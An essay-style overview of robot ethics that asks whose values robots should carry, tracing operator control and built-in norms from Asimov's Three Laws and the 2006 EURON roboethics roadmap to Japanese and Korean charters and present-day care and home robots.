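# Whose values robots should embody: operator control and ethics built into robot design

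## Who can decide how a robot behaves

Robot ethics is the part of applied ethics that deals with how people should build, use and treat robots, and how robots should act towards people. A central dispute in the field is whose values a robot should act on. A robot that works among people makes choices that matter morally, such as whether to keep what it has heard private and whether to carry out an order. Its designers settle these choices in advance, or someone settles them on the spot by giving it a command.

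The debate involves two approaches. Operator control is the power of whoever directs or supervises a working robot to limit, correct, take over or stop its decisions. Embedded ethics means moral norms that people build into the robot through its physical design, default settings, code, training or written rules. The European roboethics roadmap of 2006 called for operator control. From 2024, developers wrote "robot constitutions", which are rules in ordinary language for robots that run on AI models. The two approaches overlap. For example, a stop button gives an operator control, but an engineer has to decide to fit one and where to put it.

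### Robots and the people around them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical standards that companies adopt voluntarily. In ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a robot is a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", which in plainer words is a powered machine with a program that moves about, handles things or positions them. Autonomy here is a modest idea. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), defines it as the ability to perform intended tasks from the robot's current state and its sensor readings, without human intervention. A vacuum cleaner that steers itself round a chair leg has some. The definition implies nothing about free will, and somebody else supplies the "intended" task. (Ethicists use the same word for a person's capacity to lead her life as she chooses, which causes confusion when both kinds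 of autonomy turn up in one argument.)

Autonomy comes in degrees, and a robot can switch between them. In the ISO draft's manual mode, an operator controls the robot directly; in autonomous mode, the robot completes its mission without direct human intervention. Semi-autonomous mode combines the program with a person's commands. Whoever builds the system chooses whether the person's steering can override the program or the program can override the person's steering to avoid a collision. The draft also distinguishes the task program, which describes the job at hand, from the control program, which fixes the robot's capabilities and responses. Only the manufacturer can modify the control program after installation, so an operator who can halt a robot at any moment may still be unable to change how it responds the next time.

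Several parties can have a say in how a robot behaves. The developer designs the robot and its software, and the manufacturer makes it; they are often the same company. The owner has bought it. The operator directs or supervises it while it works, on site or remotely. The user gives it everyday instructions or is served by it. A bystander, such as a visitor, is affected by the robot but has no authority over it. A regulator is a public body that sets or enforces binding rules. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the robot's behaviour affects, including bystanders.

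Most of these parties can control the same robot at once. NEO is a humanoid for the home, for which the American company 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that the owner gives NEO a schedule of chores by voice or in an app. For a job the robot has not learned, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee in the United States steers it through a virtual-reality headset, which makes 1X an operator as well as the developer and manufacturer. The employee cannot connect until the owner lets them in, and rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while they are connected. The owner can also declare rooms off limits. 1X blocked cooking at launch, whatever an owner might prefer.

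A dinner guest in a house with a 1X robot has no say in how the robot behaves. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view, though SMARTmania points out that letters on the table remain legible. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the operator also hears through the robot, so blurring a guest's face doesn't keep the operator from hearing what the guest says.

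### Asaro's question and his three senses of robot ethics

With so many people entitled to give a robot instructions, some instructions will clash. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2006) opened *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* by asking whom a robot should obey when two humans give it conflicting orders. The options he listed were to obey its owner, the more powerful person, the one making the more ethical request or the one it likes better, or to follow the order that serves its own interests. People face such conflicts constantly, and each person settles on a way of resolving them. Because a robot is a built system, its designers have to choose a method and build it in. Asaro argued that letting the robot learn its rules would not remove the designer's responsibility, since whoever designed the learning method would still be responsible for how well it works.

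He distinguished three things that people might mean by "ethics in robotics":

1. the ethical systems built into robots;
2. the ethics of the people who design and use robots;
3. the ethics of how people treat robots.

Asaro's example of a hospital robot that dispenses drugs shows how the first two senses connect. The robot could serve patients in order of arrival. If a drug ran short during an epidemic, the hospital might prefer the robot to compare patients' needs, and reasonable people disagree about how to do that fairly. Builders who program the robot to follow an existing hospital policy also copy the policy's moral judgements, "enforcing a particular morality through the robot". The ethics in the robot (the first sense) then come from the people who wrote and adopted the policy (the second). Asaro wanted the public to be able to challenge such a robot as they would challenge an institution's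 rules, and to hold both the institution and the robot's maker accountable. The third sense includes questions such as whether robots should have rights, which matter less for deciding whose values a robot embodies.

Asaro thought that a single framework should cover all three, because each concerns how responsibility spreads across a "socio-technical system", meaning the machines together with the people and organisations around them. He worried that people who credit robots with moral agency too early will use them to dodge blame. He advised starting from legal liability, since courts assign responsibility without first agreeing on a moral theory. This is sensible, but liability law mostly determines who pays after something has gone wrong. It is less help to a designer deciding how a robot should handle two conflicting lawful orders.

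*Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, a 2019 white paper from the UK-RAS Network, separated the ethical perspective of designers and developers from that of operators, and both from the idea of robots as "moral machines" in themselves. It left open whether anyone can delegate responsibility to a machine, and raised the question of whether doing so would absolve the developers and operators.

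### Values in the design and norms the robot reasons with

Engineers can build a value into a robot without having the robot represent that value. The robot NEO, for example, has a soft body in a knitted suit to make contact with people safer, and the padding works even if nothing in its software refers to safety. The philosopher James Moor called such machines implicit ethical agents. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, he wrote that they have a built-in virtue that comes from specific hardware or programming. Vice can be built in the same way, as in his example of a computer that a virus has configured to send spam.

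Physical design can also shift control from one person to another, perhaps unintentionally. PARO, a robot seal for care homes, has its off switch between its tail fins. The review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes research which found that older people with dementia did not know how to turn it on or off. The person holding the robot often has to rely on a carer who knows about the switch to stop it.

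Default settings work similarly. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, asked focus groups about a man who did not want his care robot to alert his family whenever he fell. Most participants favoured an alert that he could delay, within narrow limits, but never switch off. A timer could implement this setting, which would rank the man's safety above his freedom even if the robot had no concept of either.

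Moor contrasted these machines with explicit ethical agents, which identify and process ethical information about a situation and work out what to do when principles conflict. Such a robot might hold the norm "keep health matters private unless someone is in danger" and have to judge whether the current facts amount to danger. It can respond to cases its designers never listed, but it can also misjudge them, which is not a risk with a built-in safety feature such as a padded arm.

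### Asimov's Three Laws

The best-known norms for a robot to reason with come from Isaac Asimov's short story *Runaround* (1942), in which an engineer recites three laws that manufacturers build into every robot's brain. First, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Second, it must obey orders from human beings unless they conflict with the First Law. Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

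In the story, this ranking fails to produce a decision. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a pool of selenium seventeen miles away. Hours later, Speedy is running in circles round the pool.

Powell works out why. The laws operate in the robot's brain as "potentials", forces of varying strength, and two things have upset their usual proportions. Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so the manufacturer strengthened the Third Law in that model, and Donovan gave his order casually, which made the Second Law's pull unusually weak. The pull of the order stays constant, while the push of self-preservation grows as Speedy gets closer to the pool, where volcanic gas can corrode him. He advances when the order is stronger, retreats when self-preservation is stronger, and circles indefinitely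 at the distance where the two are equal. This could not happen under a strict ranking, because any order would outweigh any danger to the robot, but the manufacturer had in effect turned the ranking into a set of weights that can balance.

The engineers first try adding more of the dangerous gas. That raises *D* and drives Speedy back to a new point of balance, but he drifts inward again as the gas disperses. Powell then uses the First Law by walking out into lethal sunlight and calling for help, and Speedy comes to rescue him.

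The outcome at the pool came from a design decision and a tone of voice that nobody had considered together, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator chose it. The story also has older robots that cannot walk unless a human sits on their shoulders, which gives the operator control through physical design. Powell guesses that their makers were selling the idea of safety at a time when Earth seemed likely to ban robots. When Powell is in danger, one of these robots walks to him with no rider and ignores his order to stop, because its embedded rule to protect humans overrides both the riding requirement and a direct human command.

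For Asaro's question the Three Laws have a plain gap. The Second Law requires obedience to "human beings" and doesn't rank them.

### A skipped pill and two conflicting orders

Suppose a care robot serves an 84-year-old woman in her home. Her daughter pays for it, and a company's remote operator can take control of it. One morning the woman skips a pill and asks the robot not to tell anyone, but her daughter has already told it to report everything.

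Both orders come from humans, so Asimov's Second Law doesn't determine which one the robot should obey. The First Law would resolve the conflict only if the robot could tell whether missing one pill is harmful, which depends on the drug.

Draper and Sorell drew on 21 focus groups in which 123 older people, family carers and professional carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK discussed cases close to this one. In one scenario, Marie, aged 78, has a robot that reminds her to take antibiotics, and she misleads her nurse about how much she moves around. *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) reports the discussions of Marie from the same project, so the two papers are one body of evidence. The participants were reacting to written scenarios and had not lived with such a robot, but their answers help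 to spell out what each party in the pill case can claim.

- The woman is the user, and the body and the home are hers. Participants tended to put autonomy, in the ethicists' sense, above other values except where serious harm threatened. She can also claim what *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) calls decisional privacy, the right to refuse, pause or mute a device. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a study of residents, relatives and caregivers, concluded that a robot should not disclose its conversations with residents to third parties. Her request to the robot is such a conversation.
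- The daughter is the owner, and she may well do the nursing if her mother falls ill. That gives her a claim to know about danger. "Everything" is much harder to defend: the focus groups were uneasy about health information reaching relatives. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), ten participants wanted the robot to involve a caregiver, but only in some specific instances of disorientation. Paying for the robot adds little to her claim over her mother's secrets.
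- The remote operator can claim enough access to take over safely, and the company may be liable if the robot does harm. But an operator who connects to the robot may see the pill still lying in its box, and "nobody" presumably included the operator.
- The developer decided before any of them whether the robot records missed pills and whose instruction prevails by default. It can fairly claim to know what the machine is bad at, such as telling a harmless omission from a dangerous one.
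- The doctor who prescribed the pill appears in neither order, yet may have a better claim to the information than the daughter. One family carer quoted by Bedaf and colleagues said that the doctor has to hear when a patient ignores a prescription, perhaps in confidence. Participants generally accepted health professionals seeing such data.
- A visiting care worker is a bystander whom the robot may record while it watches the pillbox. Some professional carers in the focus groups feared that robots would monitor their own work.
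- A regulator can claim to set limits on surveillance and on risk that the family and the company may not bargain away.

If the woman's mental abilities were failing, many participants would give her wishes less weight. If missing the pill were dangerous, the daughter and the doctor would each have a stronger claim.

Some participants appealed to an earlier agreement, assuming that the older person had accepted the robot on known terms and should stick to them. On that view, a woman who had agreed to reports on her medication could not cancel them as soon as they became awkward, but an instruction that the daughter later added from her phone would bind only the robot, not the woman. But agreements can become outdated. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* notes that consent is rarely a one-time event, since people's minds change with illness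 and staff and visitors come and go. The terms may also have been one-sided from the start. Whoever explains the robot to the older person can choose what to leave out, as a passage quoted in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* warns, and in this family that could easily have been the daughter or the company.

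## 2004–2007: the European roadmap asks for operator control

Two years before Asaro published his question, roboticists and scholars from the humanities discussed the ethics of designing and using robots at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held in Sanremo, Italy, on 30 and 31 January 2004. The main organiser was the Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics), an association in Genoa. Its president, the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio, had coined the word "roboethics" in 2002.

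### From Sanremo to Genoa

The organisers' closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), names a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a Catholic theological institute as partners. The speakers included Hirochika Inoue, a founder of Japanese humanoid robotics. At the closing round table, two participants offered to continue the work. Kazuo Tanie, president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the engineers' association IEEE, proposed a committee within his society, and Henrik Christensen, coordinator of the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), proposed a workshop.

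In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) wanted robotics to address its ethical questions early, because nuclear physics and genetic engineering had faced theirs only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events". EURON, which had European Commission backing, agreed to fund the workshop. The organisers planned it for Rome in October 2005 but held it in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. They hoped to produce, among other things, a "Rosetta Stone" of ethical guidelines adjusted to different cultures, religions and faiths, but they did not. The finished document's chapter on intercultural dialogue is mostly a directory of institutions.

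The workshop's main product was the 42-page *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), which sorts ethical problems by eight fields of robotics, from factory arms to toys. It credits more than 50 scientists and technologists as contributors. The organisers chose the workshop's participants for their earlier work on the subject, their "cross-cultural attitude" and their interest in applied ethics. Veruggio called the roadmap an open work and invited parliaments, universities, laboratories, ethics committees, professional bodies, industry, schools and the media to help develop it. He also invited "stakeholders", but he listed no organisation of patients, carers or others who would have to live with the robots.

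### Human ethics before robot ethics

Veruggio defined the roadmap's target as "not the robot and its artificial ethics, but the human ethics" of the people who design, manufacture and use robots. In Asaro's terms, the contributors addressed the ethics of these people and left the ethics built into robots for later.

The roadmap covers about ten years of foreseeable development, and Veruggio thought it premature to discuss robots with consciousness or free will within that period. Other problems seemed more urgent, such as terrorism, robotic implants, and armies using robots against populations that had none. He also wrote that unless roboethics first took root in society, the premises for putting an artificial ethics into robots' control systems would be missing.

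The argument about order is persuasive for robots that reason about norms, because an engineer can't program a norm that nobody has agreed on. It is weaker for the values that come with padding, default settings and the position of an off switch, which engineers build in whether or not society has agreed on them. The roadmap's target covers these choices, since they belong to the ethics of designers, but the roadmap gives designers little help in choosing between two defensible defaults.

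The roadmap lists thirteen "principles to be followed", including human dignity, informed consent, privacy and solidarity, along with many United Nations, UNESCO and European charters. Veruggio recognised that such principles can contradict one another. For example, the public's demand for accountability could conflict with a profession's wish to run its own affairs. He referred readers to UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics for ways to reconcile conflicting principles.

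Despite this list, he insisted that the roadmap could not be a declaration of principles, because the fifty experts in Genoa were not an institutional committee entitled to draw one up. They could identify problems, but they had no authority to choose a robot's values for everyone else. He was equally cautious about governments. When South Korea was drafting an ethical charter for robots, Veruggio said in *Model behaviour* that he expected the work to take some time, because a charter should contain answers and roboethics researchers were still "identifying the real questions".

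### Four views of robots and three attitudes to ethics

The roadmap sets out four views of what a robot is, without choosing between them:

- Robots are nothing but machines. They will never have consciousness, free will or more autonomy than their designer gave them. Roboethics is then a kind of engineering ethics.
- Robots have an ethical dimension. The theologian José Maria Galván held that technology is one of the things that set humans apart from animals. A humanoid robot, on his view, is a symbolic device that people make to extend their own powers, including their power to act charitably.
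- Robots are moral agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that a machine can do good or evil, and can have good or evil done to it, without free will, mental states or responsibility. He called this "mind-less morality".
- Robots are a new species. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on future technology, expected people to build machines that exceed them morally as well as intellectually.

Hall's view has the most drastic consequences for operator control. If a robot were morally better than its operator, many of the operator's corrections would make its conduct worse. In the passage that Veruggio quoted in 2005, Hall argued that people have a duty to build such machines, since it would be arrogant to think of humans as "the final word in goodness". But people would have to establish that a given robot was morally superior before giving up the power to stop it, and they have only human standards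 to judge it by. The other three views leave people in charge. Floridi's view allows an observer to call a robot's action wrong without blaming the robot, so any blame has to go to a person.

The roadmap also reports three attitudes to ethics that the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui had found among roboticists. Some considered their work strictly technical and felt no social or moral responsibility for it. Others considered short-term questions in terms of "good" and "bad", and wanted robots to respect social conventions and help people such as the elderly. A third group thought about long-term questions such as the gap between rich and poor countries, and wondered whether industrialised countries should develop robotics differently so that poorer ones would benefit more.

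In his earlier account of Cerqui's findings, Veruggio warned that the values by which the second group judged good and bad are relative: "the contemporary values of the industrialized countries". It is a pity that the roadmap leaves this out, because it is probably the most useful remark in the passage for anyone asking whose values robots should carry.

Cerqui based her three groups on two days of debate in Sanremo, and neither account gives numbers. Because the debate took place at an ethics symposium, roboticists with no interest in ethics were probably more common in the field than among the participants. That is a problem for a programme that relies on the conscience of designers. Technical standards partly address this, because a company that adopts one can require an indifferent engineer to follow it.

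### Five recommendations for commercial robots

The roadmap's most concrete proposals are in its chapter on humanoids, where they follow an argument about learning. Designers tend to copy their own idea of intelligence into a robot's control algorithm. The robot then learns from its surroundings and from the effects of its own actions, so in some situations it may do things its designers could not predict. Veruggio listed this unpredictability among the problems of humanoids, along with unreliable "internal evaluation systems", his term for the robot's means of judging its own actions.

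In response, he recommended that standards committees set up working groups to "study the possibility" of international technical and legal rules on five subjects. The wording is very cautious, and the roadmap defines a recommendation as advice that binds nobody, legally or morally. It describes each of the five measures in a sentence or two, so readers have to infer the technical requirements and the effects on different people.

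The recommendation on safety is that robots should have a means of controlling their autonomy, so that an operator can limit it "when the correct robot behaviour is not guaranteed". Such a robot needs at least one lower level of autonomy to fall back on, such as the manual mode in ISO's vocabulary. The operator's command has to reach the robot quickly, and the control software has to rank it above anything the robot has learned. The robot also needs a safe way to give up its autonomy, because some robots cannot simply stop, such as one that is halfway through lifting a patient out of bed. The recommendation gives power to the operator and, less visibly, to the developer, who decides which levels exist and how far the operator can reduce the robot's autonomy.

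On security, the roadmap proposes hardware and software keys against "inappropriate or illegal use". In practice that could mean a physical key or card, a password or a cryptographic check on every command, plus a way to cancel lost or stolen keys. Whoever issues the keys decides who can use the robot. An owner who issues them can lock out a burglar or a curious neighbour, but a manufacturer who issues them can lock out the owner as well. A key can establish only who is giving an order, not whether the order is "inappropriate", and the roadmap assigns no one to judge that.

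The third measure is a recorder like an aircraft's black box, to "register and document" the robot's behaviour. It would need an accurate clock, storage that survives a crash and resists tampering, and a log of sensor readings, commands and the people who gave them. Veruggio's list of problems includes tracing the robot's evaluations as well as its actions, but the recommendation mentions only behaviour. A record of behaviour would show that a robot let go of a cup of hot tea, but to find out why, an investigator would also need to know what the robot had detected and which options it had compared. Later designers of event recorders had to address this difficulty. A recorder can help an injured person prove a claim if she can get the data. In aviation, official investigators read the black box, but the roadmap doesn't name an investigator for robots.

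Identification numbers are the simplest of the five measures to build. The manufacturer stamps a serial number on the robot and perhaps stores it in the electronics as well. The number becomes useful when somebody keeps a register that links it to an owner, which the roadmap compares to car registration. This measure offers bystanders the most, because a person whom a delivery robot knocks over in the street could report it as she would a car. The number has to be legible from outside, like a licence plate, because a serial number under a battery cover mainly helps the manufacturer recall faulty machines.

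The last recommendation, on privacy, is to encrypt and password-protect the sensitive data that a robot needs or collects. This requires encryption in the robot's memory and on the network, and rules about who holds the passwords. These measures protect the password holders from outsiders, but they don't limit what the robot records and may not protect the people it records. In the case of the skipped pill, encryption would keep hackers from learning the mother's secret, but her daughter could still learn it if she had set the password.

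The black box also conflicts with privacy, because a more complete record of a robot's actions in a home reveals more about the lives of the people there. Veruggio listed "privacy vs. traceability of actions" among the issues on which cultures differ, but he recommended both measures without proposing a limit to either.

### Which operator, and when

Of the five recommendations, the one on safety is the most direct answer to Asaro's question. It leaves the decision to the operator when there is doubt, but it omits much that a designer would need to know.

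The roadmap does not identify the operator. Its statement of its target mentions designers, manufacturers and users, but not operators. Elsewhere, it describes service robots that "support and back up human operators", which suggests a worker standing beside the machine. The operator's identity is clear enough in a factory, where the employer trains and appoints the person at the controls. In the home of the 84-year-old woman, the operator might be the company's remote employee, the daughter or the woman herself. Each could claim the power to limit the robot's autonomy and might use it for a different purpose.

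The condition "when the correct robot behaviour is not guaranteed" is just as open to interpretation. Taken literally, it is always true of a robot that learns, since, as Veruggio had just argued, nobody can fully predict what such a robot will do. The operator could then step in at any time for any reason. On a narrower reading, the operator could step in only after a definite sign of trouble, and someone would have to decide what counts as one. The operator could judge case by case, but an autonomous robot is meant to work without someone watching it all day. The manufacturer could specify in advance the conditions in which it had tested the robot, but it would have a commercial interest in making them look broad. The robot could monitor itself and ask for help, but the reliability of its internal evaluation is the first problem on the roadmap's list.

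"Correct" needs a standard, too. A robot that keeps the mother's secret is behaving correctly by her standard and incorrectly by her daughter's.

The roadmap's most serious omission concerns operators who mean harm. It lists the danger that "ill-intentioned people" could take control of a robot and change its behaviour in dangerous or fraudulent ways, and warns that humanoids could become an "extraordinary tool used to control human beings" long before they become conscious. Security keys help against intruders, but not against an abusive relative or a dishonest employee who holds a valid key. The black box might expose such a person afterwards, if someone else could read it.

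The recommendation could mean that an operator limits the robot's autonomy only by slowing or stopping it, or that the operator can also take over its arms. A bad operator who can only slow or stop the robot can do relatively little harm, although even stopping it can hurt someone who depends on it to call for help after a fall. An operator who can take over the robot's arms can make it do anything it is capable of.

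In fairness, the contributors were proposing a subject for a working group in 2006, when a human with a stop button was a far safer choice than any moral reasoning a robot could perform. The gaps matter because the sentence is short and sensible enough to be mistaken for a finished rule.

The roadmap does not extend its call for operator control to military robots, where unpredictability would do the most harm. Its chapter on military robotics lists unpredictable behaviour from machine learning and the difficulty of assigning liability among the problems. It recommends public debate, critical thinking among scientists in military programmes, and working groups on compliance with international regulations. None of these recommendations mentions an operator's power to limit a weapon. The chapter even lists "unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans" as a possible benefit.

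The most likely explanation is that the five recommendations went to committees that write standards for commercial products and have no say over armies. Strangely, though, this means that under the roadmap a robot nanny would be subject to more control than an autonomous tank. Veruggio later took a firmer position. About five years after Sanremo, he gave an interview with his colleague Fiorella Operto. *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* discusses armed robots at length, and in it Veruggio maintained that only human beings should decide the fate of other human beings. He thought a "license to kill" for robots was too serious a matter for any one nation to settle, so he again called for an international debate.

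### Whether ethics in a robot limits its autonomy

One of the roadmap's general questions is how far the need to put roboethics into robots conflicts with developing their autonomy. Veruggio left this open, and the answer depends partly on which kind of autonomy he meant.

The roadmap sets free will aside and speaks of autonomy "in the engineering meaning" of the word. If he meant autonomy in the ethicists' sense, the contradiction is plain, because someone who can act only on rules that another person installed does not have it. In the later interview, Veruggio suggested marking such borrowed words with a star, so that humans would have intelligence and robots would have "intelligence*". Autonomy could be marked the same way, and the question would then be about autonomy*, the modest kind in ISO's vocabulary.

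Norms can reduce a robot's autonomy or increase it. A cleaning robot that may not enter an occupied bathroom will finish fewer rooms unaided, so the norm somewhat reduces its autonomy. But a hospital would be reckless to let a robot roam the wards at night without such norms. A robot that follows them needs less supervision, so it is reasonable to leave it alone for longer.

A robot that revises its behaviour as it learns may also revise how it applies a norm. The developer can prevent this by putting the norm in a part of the software that learning cannot change, for example as a fixed speed limit near people. This makes the norm predictable but crude. A norm such as "respect the patient's privacy" needs interpretation, and a robot that learns to interpret it becomes unpredictable again. Unpredictability was the original reason for wanting an operator, so the case for letting a person intervene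 grows stronger as a robot's ethics depends more on its own judgement.

An operator who limits a robot's autonomy may also switch off its norms. Suppose a care robot refuses to hold down a struggling patient. If the refusal is one of the robot's autonomous decisions, an operator can get round it by changing to manual mode. The designer could prevent that by making the refusal apply in every mode, but would then be overruling the operator. The roadmap recommends that operators have control and that designers act ethically, but it doesn't rank the two.

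### What changed in later versions

*The Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio and Operto, 2007) gave a timetable of releases. Release 1.0 went to the workshop's participants in May 2006. Release 1.1, the July 2006 text discussed so far, went to selected scholars and scientists in September. The organisers scheduled release 1.2 for internet forums in January 2007 and release 1.3 for official presentation that April at an IEEE robotics conference in Rome.

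The five recommendations hardly changed as they circulated. Veruggio's *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a paper for a December 2006 conference on humanoid robots, repeats them with trivial changes of wording, and the slides from Rome repeat them again. Neither explains who the operator is or who judges that correct behaviour is "not guaranteed".

The conference paper reproduces only the roadmap's chapter on humanoids, so it omits the military recommendations. It also leaves out the July text's remark that designers tend to copy their own conception of intelligence into their robots. Of everything in the July text, that remark comes closest to the idea that a robot may carry its designer's outlook even if nobody decided it should.

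The question about autonomy also changed, and then changed back. The July text refers to the need to implement "Roboethics" in robots, which is odd because Veruggio had defined roboethics as the ethics of humans. The conference paper refers instead to implementing "an ethics" in robots. Veruggio and Operto (2006) do the same in *Roboethics*, a journal article from the same month. The article also replaces the question of whether robots may rightly exhibit a "personality" or express "emotion" with whether people may rightly talk about robots in such terms. The Rome slides return to the July wording. These changes look more like untidy drafting than a change of mind.

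Veruggio's position changed in the later interview, where he wrote of imposing limits on robots' autonomy "up to a certain extent", especially where robots could harm people. He also cited recommendations from ETHICBOTS, a European project that had run in parallel with the roadmap. Its researchers recommended giving humans the highest rank in the control hierarchy that is compatible with cost-benefit and risk analyses, but they did not want a human to approve every action in advance. Where a robot has justified permission to override human decisions, they wanted a systematic ethical evaluation.

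This is a better guide for a designer than the 2006 sentence, because a risk analysis lets the designer decide beforehand when a human command should prevail. It also explicitly allows for cases where the command should not prevail. But like Asimov's Second Law, it fails to rank one human against another.

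## 2004–2026: national programmes, culture and industry in robot ethics

The European roadmap came from researchers who wanted an ethical debate before robots became common. In Japan and South Korea, early ethical statements about robots came from the organisers of a trade fair and officials of an industry ministry. They used much of the same vocabulary as the Europeans, but they also wanted to bring robots into wide use and build a market for them.

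### The Fukuoka declaration

On 25 February 2004, less than four weeks after the Sanremo symposium, the International Robot Fair in the Japanese city of Fukuoka issued a short World Robot Declaration. The declaration promises that "next-generation" robots will be partners that coexist with human beings, will assist people physically and psychologically, and will contribute to a safe and peaceful society.

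The rest of the declaration is about creating markets. It calls for special zones for testing robots, for public bodies to introduce robots, and for support for small companies that enter the business. It also calls for standards to promote public acceptance, whereas the roadmap's contributors wanted standards committees to study limits on a robot's autonomy. One standard, such as a limit on the force of a robot's arm, can serve both purposes, but a committee that mainly wants acceptance has less reason to adopt a costly safeguard that the public won't notice.

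None of the three promises specifies whom a robot should obey. The word "partner" makes this even less clear, since partners usually have a say in what they do together. A robot that assists someone psychologically has to influence their mood, and the declaration does not specify who decides which influence is welcome. It also does not cover operators, liability or people who would prefer not to coexist with a robot.

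The fair took place during what NISTEP, a Japanese government science policy institute, described as the first robot boom since industrial robots spread in the early 1980s. Several regions, including Kyushu, the island where Fukuoka lies, had started promotion projects because they believed robots would create new industries. Some specialists doubted that Japanese robot technology had much of a future. Two weeks after the declaration, Toyota (2004) announced "partner robots" that would work as personal assistants, citing Japan's low birth rate, its ageing population and the need for a stable labour force.

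The government had similar reasons. Kazuo Tanie, who had offered at Sanremo to set up a committee on roboethics, also chaired a robotics working group for the Japanese government. In the group's draft report, *ロボットWG報告書（案）*, Tanie and Sato expected Japan to lose 13.5 million people of working age by 2030 and to gain 9.4 million elderly people. They proposed robots for housework, and robots that would let older people and women go out to work with peace of mind. They also warned that Japan would lose its industrial advantage if it neglected robotics research. The proposal about women reflects a judgement about family life. It treats housework as what keeps women from paid jobs and robots as the remedy, whereas another committee might have proposed that men do more of the housework.

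### South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter

South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced a Robot Ethics Charter in March 2007. According to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007), the ministry wanted it to cover robot development, ethical boundaries, user ethics, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. Press reports differ on who wrote it. BBC News (2007) described a team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer. By May, Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) was describing a task force of twelve scientists, doctors and psychologists. Dawn's *S Korea on way to becoming full fledged robot producer*, an AFP article, also lists robot developers among the twelve and names Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University, as their leader. The ministry may have enlarged the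 team. None of these reports mentions a member who represented patients, care workers or consumers.

The plans Kim described to AFP closely resemble the five measures in the European roadmap. The drafters wanted to keep humans in control of robots, prevent illegal use, protect the data that robots acquire, and make robots identifiable and traceable. Reuters expected Asimov's Three Laws to serve as a model and reported that the charter would protect robots from abuse as well as humans from harm.

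One of the draft's seven brief articles applies to robots, which should obey human commands as friends, helpers and partners and must not injure people. Like Asimov's Second Law, this article doesn't rank one human's commands above another's. Manufacturers must build robots that respect human dignity, and have duties concerning recycling and data protection. Users must respect robots as friends and may not abuse them or modify them illegally. The Independent quoted a leading Korean roboticist, Jong-Hwan Kim, who expected robots to have internal states such as emotion and wanted people to treat them as they treat pets. The ban on illegal modification could protect bystanders from a robot whose owner has removed its speed limit. It could also prevent owners from changing the manufacturer's default settings when they have good reasons to do so.

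Officials were open about the charter's commercial purpose. Shim Hak-bong, who directed the ministry's robot division, told AFP that it reflected a determination "to secure the upper hand in the field of service robots". Kim Dae-won told the agency that the drafters did not mean to restrict the development of robotics. Of the two students Reuters interviewed, one feared that early restraints would slow the technology down, and the other thought that robot ethics would show the public that science is safe.

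The ministry missed its dates for publishing the charter. Reuters reported that it would appear online in early June 2007 and that the government planned to print it in elementary school textbooks. AFP later gave the date as the end of the year. In March 2008, South Korea passed the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008), which gave the charter an odd legal basis. Under Article 18, the government "may" enact a charter but does not have to. Yet Article 5 requires it to draw up a plan for the robot industry every five years, and each plan must deal with putting the charter into practice.

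The act also changed whom the charter addresses. In 2007, Shim had spoken of an ethical code "for robots and robot users and manufacturers". The act defines the charter as a code of conduct for people who develop, manufacture and use robots, and no longer includes the robots themselves. The project thus came to share Veruggio's focus on the ethics of people. The definition also omits bystanders and operators who are neither developers nor users.

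The government never adopted the charter. In 2018, when the act was about to expire, a group of scholars published a revised draft and tried to win support for it. Parliament extended the act to June 2028, but in 2024 there was still no formal plan to adopt any version of the charter. The act's decree, as published by the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024), still has articles on a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee and on the content of the charter.

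One likely reason for the neglect is that few Koreans had much contact with robots. As recently as 2022, sales of industrial robots in Korea were about three times those of service robots, and machines such as welding arms behind fences raise few questions about privacy or respect. After the program AlphaGo beat the Korean go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, artificial intelligence dominated public debate, and people began asking about AI the questions that a robot charter might have answered.

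### Rebellious tools in Japanese stories

The roadmap's contributors attributed national differences to culture. They contrasted Western stories of creations that turn on their makers with Japanese mythology, which they said has no rebellious machines. If they are right, Japanese users might need less reassurance than Europeans and want less control over a robot.

The claim is hard to maintain if taken literally. In *Tsukumogami ki*, an illustrated tale from medieval Japan, household tools thrown away during the year-end cleaning turn into vengeful spirits. They attack their former owners until Buddhist powers subdue and convert them. The tools are not machines in the modern sense, but the story is as close to a robot revolt as a medieval storyteller could easily get. Twentieth-century Japanese audiences also had stories about robots revolting. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots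 wipe out humanity, was staged in Tokyo in 1924, and in Osamu Tezuka's comic *Metropolis* (1949) an artificial being leads a robot uprising.

The Western half of the contrast is also too simple. *Making robotic autonomy through science, ethics and law?*, by Rommetveit, Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues, mentions the golden assistants of the Greek god Hephaestus among the old images behind modern robots. Those assistants serve him faithfully.

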